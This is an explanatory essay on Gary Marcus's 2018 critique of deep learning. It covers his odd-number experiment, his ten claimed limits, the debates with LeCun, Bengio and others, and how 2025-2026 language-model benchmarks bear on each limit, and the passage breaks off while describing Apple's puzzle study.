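# Gary Marcus's "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" (2018) and the debate it started

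## What did the paper argue, and on what evidence?

*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, a 27-page paper by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, lists ten weaknesses of deep learning, the technique behind most modern artificial intelligence. It concludes that other methods must supplement deep learning if AI is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Marcus means machines that can solve unfamiliar problems with human-like flexibility. Leading researchers disputed the paper within days of its release in January 2018, and the argument has continued since.

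Marcus was then a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, known for his work on how children learn language. He had also founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, sold it to Uber, and launched Uber's AI laboratory, as Joyner reported in *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial Intelligence Contrarian* (2017).

Deep learning trains neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units. Input units represent things like pixels or words, output units give the answer, and "hidden" layers lie between them. A network with many hidden layers is called deep. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training starts with random weights. It uses an algorithm called backpropagation to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error on an example, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats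 the process until the network usually gives the right outputs. In 2018 most deep learning was supervised, meaning that people had labelled each training example with the right answer. Marcus's standard example is the 2012 network of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, which set a record on the image-recognition contest ImageNet. It had 60 million weights and other adjustable parameters, and it learned from about a million labelled images in roughly a thousand categories. Marcus defines deep learning as "essentially a statistical technique for classifying patterns" and leaves its other uses to a footnote, which critics later held against him.

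### The odd and even numbers

The argument goes back to an experiment that Marcus ran in 1997. He trained a small network to learn the identity function, which returns whatever number it is given. Each input unit represented one binary digit, so 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1, and a matching row of output units gave the answer. Marcus trained the network only on even numbers, then tested it on both even and odd numbers. It reproduced the even numbers it had seen and some that it hadn't. After training on 2, 4, 8 and 12, for example, it could reproduce 6 and 14. But it got every odd number wrong, answering 14 when given 15, for instance.

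*Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) describes one version, which used a network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units. When Marcus trained it on all 1,024 possible inputs, it mastered the task. When he trained it only on the half representing even numbers, it turned a string of ten 1s into nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of hidden layers or the order of the examples made no difference.

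The error comes from how backpropagation changes weights. It multiplies the learning rate, the error signal at the unit where the connection ends, and the activation of the unit where it starts. The training examples were all even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so the last input unit always had an activation of zero and the weights leading out of it kept their random starting values. The last output unit had a target of 0 on every example, so training reduced its activation until it stayed off whatever the rest of the network did. When the network is given 15, which is 1111 in binary, it reproduces the first three digits correctly, but the last output unit stays off and the result is 1110, or 14.

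A person who sees that three columns copy guesses that the fourth does too. The network cannot make this inference, because the formula for adjusting the weights into one output unit contains no term for the targets of the others. The output units share a hidden layer, but the network still has to learn the step from hidden layer to output separately for each of them. Training on a related task did not help either. In a follow-up, Marcus first taught the network to copy all numbers, including odd ones, and then taught it to reverse the digits, using only even numbers. It did not extend the reversal to odd numbers.

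Marcus called the region covered by a network's training examples its training space. Giving right answers inside that space is interpolation, and giving them outside it is extrapolation, which his networks could not do. He granted in 1998 that answering 14 for 15 was a perfectly reasonable induction. No binary number in the training data ended in 1, so the rule "copy even numbers, subtract one from odd numbers" fit every example as well as "copy" did. He objected that people don't generalise that way.

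For adults he had only informal tests. The better evidence is an experiment with seven-month-old infants, which he describes in *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003), a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*, first published in 2001. The infants listened for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" with a fixed pattern, such as *ga na ga* and *li ti li*. They then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, half in the old pattern (*wo fe wo*) and half in a different one (*wo fe fe*), and they looked longer towards the speaker when the pattern changed. Since the syllables were new, the infants had apparently learned something more abstract than the sounds. Psychologists went on to dispute whether they had learned a rule or a subtler kind of statistics.

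The network's failure is real, but it depends on the design. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) reran the task with five-digit numbers. A plain network failed again, but a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, learned to copy, as did other designs. One of these combined the binary digits into a single quantity, which reduces copying to fitting a straight line. How the inputs are encoded matters too. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) proves that a broad class of learners, including deep networks trained by backpropagation, cannot extend an identity rule to unseen items when each item has its own unit. Spreading an item over several units allows partial success. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) raises the more basic difficulty that input and output units form two separate spaces, and there need not be a single,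 unambiguous identity function between them. The network lacks the cue that people get from seeing the columns lined up.

Marcus accepted part of this from the start. He granted in the 2018 paper that convolution solves one related class of problems, recognising an object that has shifted within an image, but denied that it solves the rest. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) he agreed that any number of fixes could be "hacked together" for the odd numbers and said he used the example only for exposition. The argument therefore depends on whether larger networks fail in the same way on problems that matter.

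Marcus treats data hunger, poor transfer, weak open-ended inference and easy fooling as extensions of one fault, the inability to generalize outside the training examples. He gives the connection only a sentence, but it is easy to fill in. A system that can only interpolate needs closely spaced examples across the whole range of inputs it will have to handle, which takes a lot of data. A small change to a task can put its inputs outside that range. Because the number of possible sentences is endless, much of what a reader has to infer from them will fall outside it too, and anyone who wants to fool the system need only find an input that the examples don't cover. The weak point in this argument is the meaning of "outside". In 1998 an input was outside the training space if it contained a feature value that had never occurred in training, and Marcus's derivation covers exactly that case. In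 2018 he speaks more loosely of a cloud of points around the examples. A lightly defaced stop sign, or a paragraph with one extra sentence made of ordinary words, may fall outside that cloud without containing a new feature value.

### The ten limits

Marcus lists ten limits of deep learning, and nine of the headings contain the words "thus far". His evidence is uneven. He cites experiments showing that deep networks transfer poorly to new problems, struggle with hierarchical structure and can be fooled. For most of the other limits, he relies on examples, analogies and other researchers' statements.

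Marcus first argues that deep learning needs too much data. He defines a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under the age of 21, and points out that readers can tell at once whether they or their parents have any. Deep learning, he writes, had no mechanism for learning a concept from a verbal definition, and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples. The infant study, and work by Brenden Lake and colleagues on how quickly people learn complex rules, provide experimental support for his claim about people. The schmister example is a thought experiment, and Marcus reports no test of a network on it. He does cite Hinton, a proponent of deep learning, who had written that convolutional networks might face "exponential inefficiencies" in coping with new viewpoints on an object.

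Marcus next argued that deep learning is shallow and transfers poorly. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built a system that learned dozens of Atari video games by trial and error and matched or beat human experts at many of them. A popular video showed it playing Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, with the comment that after 240 minutes the system "realizes" that tunnelling through the wall works best. Marcus denied that it realised any such thing, citing work from the start-up Vicarious. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, a more efficient successor to DeepMind's system, on standard Breakout and then made small changes to the game, such as moving the paddle to a different height or putting a wall in the middle of the screen. People adapt easily to such changes, but A3C failed to transfer what it had learned. The rival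 system that Kansky and colleagues proposed handled the variations without further training, but it was given a list of objects that a vision system had already picked out. This considerable advantage weakens the case for the rival system, but not the evidence that A3C transferred poorly.

As evidence about language, Marcus cited Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). They tested models on SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a stretch of text from the paragraph. They replaced some of a question's words with opposites or closely related words, invented a false answer of the right type, combined the two into a statement and had crowdworkers correct the grammar. Then they added the statement to the end of the paragraph. One paragraph named John Elway as the quarterback who had played in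 Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. When they added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a model that had answered correctly switched to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen models, the average score, which measures word overlap between the given and correct answers, fell from 75% to 36%.

People also did worse in Jia and Liang's tests, dropping from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of this drop came from the method, which tried up to five distractors per question and kept the worst result. With a single distractor chosen at random, people scored 89.2 and the best model 56. One of the sixteen models was a logistic regression, a much older statistical method than deep learning, and its score also fell by more than half. This counts slightly against Marcus, because it means that reliance on surface cues was a fault of trained models generally, though deep networks had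 not overcome it.

Marcus's third limit concerns hierarchical structure. In a sentence like *the teenager who crossed the Atlantic set a record*, one clause sits inside another, but language models of the time treated sentences as sequences of words. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had objected to earlier networks on similar grounds in 1988, and Lake and Marco Baroni tested the objection in 2017. They found that recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, did well when the test resembled the training material. But they wrote that the networks "fail spectacularly" when they have to combine known parts systematically in new ways. This is the most direct experimental support in the paper, because Marcus had predicted in *The Algebraic Mind* that such networks would have difficulty with something close to this.

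Marcus gives less evidence on open-ended inference. He contrasts *John promised Mary to leave* with *John promised to leave Mary* and points out that a system that cannot tell them apart cannot work out who is leaving whom. Machine readers had done well on SQuAD, where the text contains the answer, but much less well on questions that required combining several sentences or drawing on background knowledge. He states without qualification that no deep learning system came near human accuracy at this kind of inference, but gives no figures.

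Marcus bases the fifth item, transparency, on how neural networks are built. A programmer can give a variable a descriptive name like "last_character_typed", but a network's makers can identify its millions of parameters only by their position. This could matter in medical diagnosis or financial trading, where people may want reasons for a decision, though Marcus concedes that it is unclear how much it matters in the long run.

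He also complains that deep learning ignores prior knowledge. He cites a network that learned from pixels to predict whether towers of blocks would fall, without being given Newton's laws. He blames a culture of contests in which a single data set contains everything needed to solve a problem. He contrasts those problems with questions that anyone can answer without training, such as whether a polyester shirt would do for a salad, or whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had even tried to tackle such questions with deep learning. He offers no test showing that it would fail, yet he makes his strongest claim on the list here, writing that common-sense problems "essentially lie outside the scope" of what deep learning is appropriate for.

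Marcus gives the seventh and eighth limits a paragraph each. The seventh is that deep learning finds correlations but has no built-in way to represent causes. A network can learn that height and vocabulary are correlated across a population, but it has more trouble representing the reason, which is that children grow while they learn words. The eighth is that deep learning assumes a stable world, so it suits the board game Go, whose rules never change, better than politics or economics. Marcus warns that using it to predict share prices could end like Google Flu Trends, which forecast epidemics from search data and then missed the peak of the 2013 flu season. Google Flu Trends was not a deep network, so the case is an analogy.

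The paper again cites experiments for its ninth limit, that deep learning gives good approximations that nobody can fully trust. Researchers had got image classifiers to take patterns of yellow and black stripes for school buses. Others had made a system mistake lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs, or had printed a plastic turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. Four years after the first reports of such weaknesses, Marcus found no robust remedy. These cases show that the systems make errors unlike human ones, but they provide little evidence of how often such errors would occur by chance, because in several of them researchers had searched for an input that would fool the system.

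The paper's last argument concerns engineering. A team at Google had called machine learning "the high-interest credit card of technical debt", meaning that it is easy to build a system that works in limited circumstances but hard to guarantee that it will work in others. Léon Bottou, a machine-learning researcher, had made a similar point by contrasting machine learning with aircraft engines, which engineers build from parts whose performance they can guarantee. Most of this evidence is expert opinion, though Marcus also cites a 2017 study by Peter Henderson and colleagues that found serious problems of replication in deep reinforcement learning, the family of methods used in the Atari-playing systems.

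### Hype, and what to do instead

One of Marcus's fears for the field was another "AI winter", a collapse in interest and funding like that of the 1970s, after a British report by James Lighthill judged AI too brittle and narrow for practical use. He thought the field was promising more than it had delivered. Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, had written that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought. Marcus replied that people understand sentences in less than a second, which machines still could not do. Facebook had already cut back M, its general-purpose assistant, and he suggested that disappointment over driverless cars could bring a sharp downturn.

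Marcus said his largest fear was that the field would get stuck in a "local minimum". In the mathematics of training, this is a solution that no small change can improve, although a much better one exists further off. He worried that researchers who kept refining deep learning might neglect riskier ideas that would lead further. Some years earlier, he had asked whether AI was making real progress in a talk for the website Edge, *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*. He complained there that nobody would trust Google Translate with a legal document.

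Marcus's paper closes with four proposals. The first is unsupervised learning, which doesn't need labelled data. Marcus was unenthusiastic about the version promoted by Hinton and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's best-known AI researcher. LeCun wanted networks to learn by predicting the next frame of a video, an approach now usually called self-supervised learning. Marcus expected the main problems to remain, since such systems would still need a lot of data and lack explicit variables. He was more interested in how children learn. His daughter, for example, had set herself the goal of climbing through the gap between the seat and the back of a chair, and had worked out how to do it.

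The second proposal, which matters most to the later debate, is to join deep learning to symbol manipulation, the older style of AI that computes with explicit variables and rules. The equation f = ma gives the right force for any mass and acceleration, including values no one has tried before. The network in the odd-number experiment could not generalize in this way. Marcus admits that purely symbolic systems were often brittle. He suggests that deep learning could handle perception while symbols handle inference and abstraction, and he points to early hybrids such as the differentiable neural computer, a network attached to an external memory. But he acknowledges that none of them had yet scaled to anything like general intelligence. In early 2018, the proposal therefore had hardly any experimental support, unlike his criticisms of deep learning.

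His other two suggestions are to borrow from psychology and to set harder tests. Psychology might supply hypotheses about what human minds start with, such as notions of objects, space and time, and about how common sense develops. The tests he lists are tasks that no fixed set of labelled examples could cover:

- answering open-ended questions about an arbitrary video, text or podcast;
- passing an eighth-grade science exam, including the questions that a web search cannot answer;
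- playing new games with the help of skills learned in other games;
- building a tent or an IKEA shelf from the instructions, with a robot.

Marcus writes in the paper, "I don't think that we need to abandon deep learning," and compares it to a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and pliers. He says that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", but that nothing is wrong with the underlying mathematics. He again called for using both deep learning and symbolic methods in a December 2018 essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*.

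### Twenty years of the same argument

Marcus had made most of these arguments in 1998, against psychologists who held that networks could explain the human mind without rules or symbols, a position known as eliminative connectionism. One of his examples was a network that Hinton had built in 1986 to learn family relationships. Hinton trained it on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees, and in two runs it got three and then all four of the remaining facts right. Marcus objected that everyone in the test facts had also appeared in the training facts. Each new person would need a new unit with untrained weights, so a network trained on the fact that Abel is the sibling of Cain could not infer that Cain is the sibling of Abel.

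*The Algebraic Mind* refined the claim in a way that the 2018 paper omits. In the book, Marcus rejected the simple statement that networks of this kind cannot represent rules. A network that represents a variable with a single unit, whose activation stands for the number itself, will extend the identity function to any number because it has only one weight to learn. A network that spreads the variable over several units can also represent the rule, given the right weights, but backpropagation will not find those weights from examples that leave out some of the units. The fault he identified was therefore in how the networks learn. His remedy was a network that implements operations over variables, built in by either evolution or an engineer.

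By 2012, the year of the ImageNet result, he was applying the argument to engineering. In a piece for The New Yorker, *Is "Deep Learning" a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), he predicted that deep learning would have trouble with causes, logical inference and abstract ideas like "sibling" and "identical to", the ideas behind his earlier examples of family trees and odd numbers. He also noted that Watson, the IBM machine that had won the quiz show Jeopardy!, used techniques like deep learning as only one element in a complicated ensemble. In the 2018 paper he quotes the prediction and judges that many of its concerns "remain valid". The psychological argument needed only to show that networks and people generalise differently, and the answer 14 is enough for that. The forecast about engineering needs more evidence, because a builder can change the architecture, the encoding or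 the amount of data until the gap no longer matters for the task.

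## How did deep learning researchers answer, and what did Marcus reply?

On October 5, 2017, three months before he posted the paper, Marcus publicly debated its main theme with Yann LeCun at New York University. They discussed whether AI needs more "innate machinery", meaning structure that engineers build in before a system starts to learn. According to the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness's announcement, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* (2017), LeCun held that general learning mechanisms would matter most. Marcus held that AI systems would stay limited without much more built-in machinery for particular domains.

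In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) recounts proposing ten things to build in, among them representations of objects, operations over variables, causality and a capacity to weigh costs against benefits. When the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed LeCun on the list, LeCun said that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus replies that convolution, LeCun's best-known work, builds in one of the ten, the recognition of shifted objects, and that LeCun concluded in 1989 that generalisation improves with the amount of built-in knowledge. This shows that building in an ability can help, though not that a network could never learn it. Marcus concedes that nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of built-in knowledge that help across many problems.

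The evening was friendly. Marcus recalls in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* that LeCun had agreed that day to a list of points they shared. He dates their break to January 2, 2018, when he posted the paper and LeCun dismissed it as "mostly wrong".

### Supervised learning and the rest

LeCun suggested that Marcus might have confused deep learning with supervised learning, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). Some Reddit users complained that Marcus had ignored generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, and methods that learn from only a few examples.

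Marcus distinguishes deep learning from supervised learning in the paper. He writes that deep learning and unsupervised learning "are not in logical opposition", and he discusses LeCun's plan to train networks on unlabelled video. In a footnote he lists other uses of deep learning, such as compressing images, creating synthetic ones and learning probability distributions, but says they are outside the article's scope. Some of his evidence comes from systems that played Atari games, which learned from game scores rather than by supervised learning.

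The complaint applies more strongly to the breadth of Marcus's conclusion. He sets those other uses aside but still concludes that there is "no general solution within deep learning" to the problem of generalising outside the training space, a claim that covers them too. He deals with networks that learn by prediction in a few lines and cites no experiment. That omission turned out to matter because large language models later came out of that branch. In his December 2018 essay for Nautilus, he still called deep learning "a tool for perceptual classification", without defending that narrow description.

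### Representations and a new style of programming

Thomas Dietterich, a former chair of the machine-learning conference NIPS, answered the paper with at least ten tweets. In the first, reproduced in The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works* (2018), he called it disappointing and complained that Marcus barely addressed achievements such as translation. Synced reports that he went on to say that networks learn representations as well as mappings. A translation network reads a sentence, represents it in memory and then generates a translation, and he thought this worked better than anything the older symbolic AI had produced.

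This was partly unfair. Marcus does say that deep learning can "self-generate intermediate representations", such as units that respond to horizontal lines, and he twice names translation among its successes. But he never considers how its success at translation affects his argument. He writes that understanding language means mapping a potentially infinite range of sentences onto an equally vast range of meanings, and that deep learning is poorly suited to this. Translation programs also have to handle an endless supply of new sentences, and neural networks had overtaken symbolic systems at that task. Passable translation may not require understanding what a text implies, and Jia and Liang's distractor sentences are some evidence that networks did not understand it. That would defend his claim about understanding, but it would not explain why networks did so well on open-ended input.

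Dietterich also described deep learning as "differentiable programming". Engineers assemble a program from parts whose output changes smoothly when their weights change, so backpropagation can tune all the parts together. He listed convolution, memory units and routing units among the reusable parts the field had found so far. Marcus did not object. In the paper, he had praised early systems of this kind, and later that month he observed that each has a built-in set of microprocessor-like instructions that operate on variables. Marcus saw Dietterich's example of where deep learning was going as a step towards the hybrids he wanted.

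### "Exactly zero"

LeCun said the paper contained "exactly zero" valuable recommendations. In November 2018 he told Marcus to stop making a career of criticising deep learning without proposing practical alternatives. Marcus replied in Nautilus that science needs its critics, and that LeCun himself had criticised deep reinforcement learning and neuromorphic computing, which models hardware on the brain. LeCun granted on Twitter that people may criticise without offering an alternative, but said they can't get credit for a solution unless they propose one.

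LeCun's count of zero valuable recommendations was too low. He was promoting one of Marcus's four, unsupervised learning, though in a version that Marcus doubted. By the end of the year Marcus could also point to a hybrid system that worked. Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette of DeepMind had concluded that a standard multilayer network could not solve Fizz-Buzz, a counting game in which players replace multiples of three and five with words. Their own system, which combined backpropagation with explicit variables and operations on them, did far better. But Fizz-Buzz is a toy problem, and Marcus did not build the system. LeCun was right on the narrower point that Marcus had supplied directions and test tasks but no algorithm that an engineer could try.

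### Who said it first

The November dispute began when Marcus agreed with Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning. Bengio had told Technology Review that he wanted to build on the method and extend it to "reasoning, learning causality, and exploring the world". Marcus shared the interview on Twitter and remarked that he had been saying something similar since 2012. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning professor whom Marcus thanks in the paper for comments, retorted that saying something louder is not the same as saying it first.

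A blogger later read Lipton's retort as an admission that Marcus was right. Lipton objected to the word "admission" because he agreed with the broader point and had made similar criticisms of his own field in technical papers and the press. He disputed only the claim that Marcus had originated the argument, and he named Judea Pearl, known for his work on causal reasoning, as someone who had argued the limits of curve fitting earlier and more rigorously.

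Marcus makes a narrower claim in Nautilus. He writes that, as far as he knew, he was the first to say, in his 2012 New Yorker piece, that deep learning by itself "wouldn't be a panacea". That may be so, but the wider case against neural networks is older, and Marcus cites some of it in the paper, including Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 article and Pearl's 2000 book. He also lists researchers who had stressed similar limits in the previous year.

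Whether Marcus was the first to point out deep learning's limits has no bearing on whether they are real. But when he says "I told you so", he treats researchers who criticize their own methods as converts to his view. In September 2017 he tweeted that Hinton had confirmed what Marcus had been saying for two decades. Hinton had said that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, but he was worried about its dependence on labelled data and thought that researchers would probably have to invent entirely new methods. He did not want to return to symbols, and in a 2015 talk that Marcus attended, he had compared believing in reasoning with formal symbols to believing in the luminiferous aether, the medium through which physicists once wrongly supposed that light travels.

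### No proof of a limit

Dietterich raised a different objection in November 2018, when asked about the scope of deep learning. He said that nobody had formally shown a limit. Marcus conceded in Nautilus that this was "technically correct" but offered evidence of limits, citing weak reasoning, poor language comprehension and adversarial examples. He added a new study by Michael Alcorn, Anh Nguyen and colleagues, who had shown image classifiers familiar objects in unusual positions. One network mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplow. Marcus argued that it could not tell an accidental association, such as the snow that often surrounds snowplows, from an essential feature, such as the plow. LeCun compared the images to Picasso paintings, a weak answer because some of the images were ordinary photographs.

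Failures like these are evidence about particular networks and their training data. Training on more pictures of overturned buses might fix this failure without solving the general problem. No one has proved a general limit on deep learning, but that is no reason to think none exists. Marcus's 1998 derivation and the later proof in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* come closest, but both depend on how the inputs are encoded. Marcus also accepts that deep networks could in principle represent any finite mapping if they had infinite data, so a limit would have to concern what they can learn from limited examples. Any proof would have to assume a specific architecture, encoding and dataset, and an engineer could then change any of the three.

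Marcus promised in a tweet to eat his "proverbial hat", or give to charity, if anyone showed him a deep network that could "invent math and astronomy", but he did not say what would count as inventing them. The Next Web's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter* (2018) reproduces the tweet.

### The same faults, different conclusions

In late November LeCun conceded in a tweet that, since deep learning existed and AGI did not, it was obvious to everyone that something was missing. He said the interesting question was what, and he expected deep learning to be "part of the solution". Marcus also wanted to keep deep learning, so the two now differed mainly over what was missing and whether it would resemble symbols at all. Lipton, who also accepted the faults, said he was considerably more sceptical than Marcus that AGI was near.

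In *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, Tsimenidis (2020) discusses Marcus's paper and goes further than Marcus did. He calls the failure of networks to extrapolate "absolute" and traces nearly all their limits to a lack of understanding. But he doubts Marcus's earlier claim that backpropagation fails because it trains the output units independently, since he sees no reason why a more global method would succeed where every other learning algorithm has failed. He concludes that the philosopher John Searle was right. Searle had imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. This is awkward support for Marcus. Searle aimed the argument at programs that manipulate symbols, so if it holds against neural networks, it also holds against hybrids that combine the two.

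LeCun's tweet also defined deep learning as "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions", which covers any system that learns by small adjustments that reduce its error, whatever its internal structure. Marcus classifies networks by that structure. He calls a network "implementational" if it contains mechanisms that correspond to variables and to operations on them. To compute x = y + 2 for any y, such a network needs a place to hold the value of y, a way to put a value such as 5 there, which he calls binding, and a procedure that adds 2 to whatever value is there. Engineers can build all of this out of artificial neurons, for instance with banks of units that store a code for each value, much as a computer stores codes for letters. An "eliminative" network, such as the one that answered 14 for 15, has no such mechanisms. Marcus argued in *The Algebraic Mind* that only implementational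 network models captured the facts about human language.

A network with that kind of memory, trained by backpropagation, is deep learning by LeCun's definition and symbol manipulation by Marcus's. Real systems raise the same difficulty:

- DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go, as "pure reinforcement learning" from a blank slate. Marcus counts it as a hybrid, because its programmers had given it the rules and a tree search, a procedure for examining moves and countermoves.
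- LeCun himself described Facebook's program for the video game StarCraft as "largely rule based", with a little machine learning.
- OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019. Marcus pointed out that a conventional algorithm had worked out the solution, and others replied that the robot could have learned that part too, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* (2019).

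Marcus's distinction is coherent, but he could easily misuse it. If he calls a network implementational because it works, then nothing could disprove his claim that only such networks work. To test the claim fairly, someone would have to look for variables and operations inside a network before finding out how well it generalises. That is hard, especially if training can produce such mechanisms without an engineer putting them there. Marcus says in Nautilus that what matters is how a system works, not what people call it. His best guess is that some parts of a generally intelligent system will map onto symbol manipulation and others won't, which rules out very little.

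### Montreal, December 2019

Marcus and Bengio debated the best way forward for AI on December 23, 2019 at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reports that they found common ground on hybrid systems, which combine deep learning with other methods, but differed over terminology and history. They also differed over where reasoning should come from. According to a post on gigasquid's personal blog, *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* (2020), Bengio argued that deep learning could reach general AI within its own paradigm, while Marcus wanted symbolic methods and ideas from other disciplines.

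The organisers' page, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, lists what each man asked the audience to read. Bengio's list includes papers on networks that learn causal models and a talk on moving deep learning from "System 1" to "System 2", psychologists' names for fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Marcus chose *The Algebraic Mind* and his infant study. According to a viewer's notes, *#AIDebate* (2020), Bengio treated changes in the data as a challenge and "attention" as the solution. Attention lets a network learn which information to draw on at each step. So Bengio hoped to get reasoning from training, with some help from the architecture, while Marcus wanted engineers to supply the variables and operations. Their positions may be closer than they sound, because an attention mechanism that can fetch a stored item regardless of what it is does something close to variable binding.

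The argument over the definition of deep learning continued into January. Marcus published a post-mortem on December 26 with the subtitle "The Deep Learning Pivot", and Bengio replied the same day. On December 27 Marcus objected that a research programme is not a set of techniques, and Bengio posted a definition of deep learning. In March 2020 Marcus told MIT Technology Review that Bengio had said in the debate that deep learning's only commitment was to be "neurologically based". According to the viewer's notes, Bengio defined neural networks by gradient descent, the method of small adjustments in LeCun's definition. The meaning of Marcus's thesis depends on which definition is used. If deep learning is anything modelled on the brain, "deep learning alone" excludes almost nothing. If deep learning is whatever gradient descent can train, the phrase excludes AlphaGo Zero's hand-written tree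 search but not a network with trainable variables.

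## Which of the ten limits still hold in the systems of 2026?

In 2018 Marcus doubted that learning by prediction from unlabelled data would fix the problems he had listed. He saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference, interpretability or debuggability". Nearly all the leading AI systems of 2026 were first trained this way. He was wrong about inference but, so far, mostly right about interpretability and debuggability.

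A large language model (LLM) starts as a network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. During training, backpropagation adjusts the network's weights to give the word that actually follows a slightly higher probability. Because the correct answer is already in the text, nobody has to label anything, and developers can train on trillions of words. Training reinforces anything that improves the predictions, including grammar, facts and the way an argument usually goes.

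After training a model on prediction, developers train it further to follow instructions. Since late 2024, they have also trained models to write out their reasoning before they answer, using problems whose solutions a program can check. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) gives an idea of how much this reasoning adds. Models from before late 2024 solved almost none of its 300 logic puzzles, and OpenAI's o3 solved 3.0% in early 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27.3% when it reasoned first and 0.3% when it did not.

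### Data hunger

Training an LLM still takes far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the first limit still holds for training. But a trained model can learn something new from its prompt, the text a user gives it, without any change to its weights. Current chatbots can use Marcus's word "schmister" as soon as someone defines it, but this is now a poor test because his definition has been online since 2018 and is probably in their training data.

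In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on material they could not have memorised, a list pairing common five-letter words with random whole numbers between −99 and 99. They put the list in the prompt with a few worked examples, then asked the models to look up one word after another and keep a running total of the numbers. In one experiment with seven fairly small models, all but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. A list of arbitrary numbers is simpler than a family relation, but the result does show that networks can use definitions they have seen once, although they do not retain them after the prompt is gone.

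### Hierarchy and composition

The recurrent networks that Lake and Baroni tested in 2017 failed when they had to combine known parts in new ways. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in the Nature paper *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* that a standard attention-based network could do this about as well as people. They trained it on many small invented languages with different words and rules, to give it practice at working out a new language from a few examples. They changed the training but built in no symbolic rules. The network still failed on tests that required longer outputs or more complex sentence structures than it had practised.

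LLMs also have trouble with long tasks. In the running-total task, looking up a number and adding it are both easy, yet the best of the small models had less than a 50% chance of keeping the total correct through 15 turns when it answered without reasoning. Written reasoning made a large difference. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not manage even four steps at once, while R1, a version of it trained to reason, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. The third limit, as Marcus stated it, therefore largely no longer holds. Networks can combine parts they know, but they still tend to make a mistake somewhere in a long chain of steps.

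### Inference, knowledge and causes

In 2018, Marcus claimed that no deep learning system came near human accuracy at open-ended inference, the fourth of his limits. He meant inferring what a text leaves unsaid, and solving riddles and wordplay is fairly close to that. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) uses puzzles that people wrote and whose answers an online community checked. On a sample of 255, with hints, GPT-6.1 Sol got 74.8% right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 66.1%. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but together with AI proofs of long-open conjectures in mathematics, they make the fourth limit untenable as Marcus worded it.

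The sixth limit, poor use of prior knowledge, has also mostly gone. Marcus wanted engineers to build the knowledge in, but LLMs instead absorb an enormous amount of it from text. They now have no trouble with questions like whether a polyester shirt would do for a salad, and his claim that such questions lay outside deep learning's scope has held up worse than anything else on his list.

The limit on causation is harder to judge. Text contains many statements about causes and reports of what happened when somebody intervened, so a model trained on it can explain why height and vocabulary rise together in children, though it may only be recalling the explanation. Scores on riddles do not measure whether a model can work out an unknown cause from data that fit several explanations. Marcus's narrower complaint, that deep learning has no built-in representation of causes, is still true of next-word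 prediction, but it is unsettled whether models need one.

### Transfer and extrapolation

In 2017, raising the paddle slightly was enough to make the Breakout-playing system fail. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gives LLMs a comparable test, using both real riddles and questions that look like riddles but contain no trick. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 98.8% of the riddles correctly but only 30.1% of the look-alikes. It looked for a trick in 77.8% of the look-alikes, and GPT-5.4 did so in 68.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 3.4% and answered 91.1% correctly. Since all three are LLMs, the fault probably lies in how developers trained particular models, and another developer can avoid it.

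The best-known test of extrapolation came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that an experimenter can enlarge without changing the rules:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
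- Checker Jumping: swap two rows of n checkers by sliding and jumping, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: ferry pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
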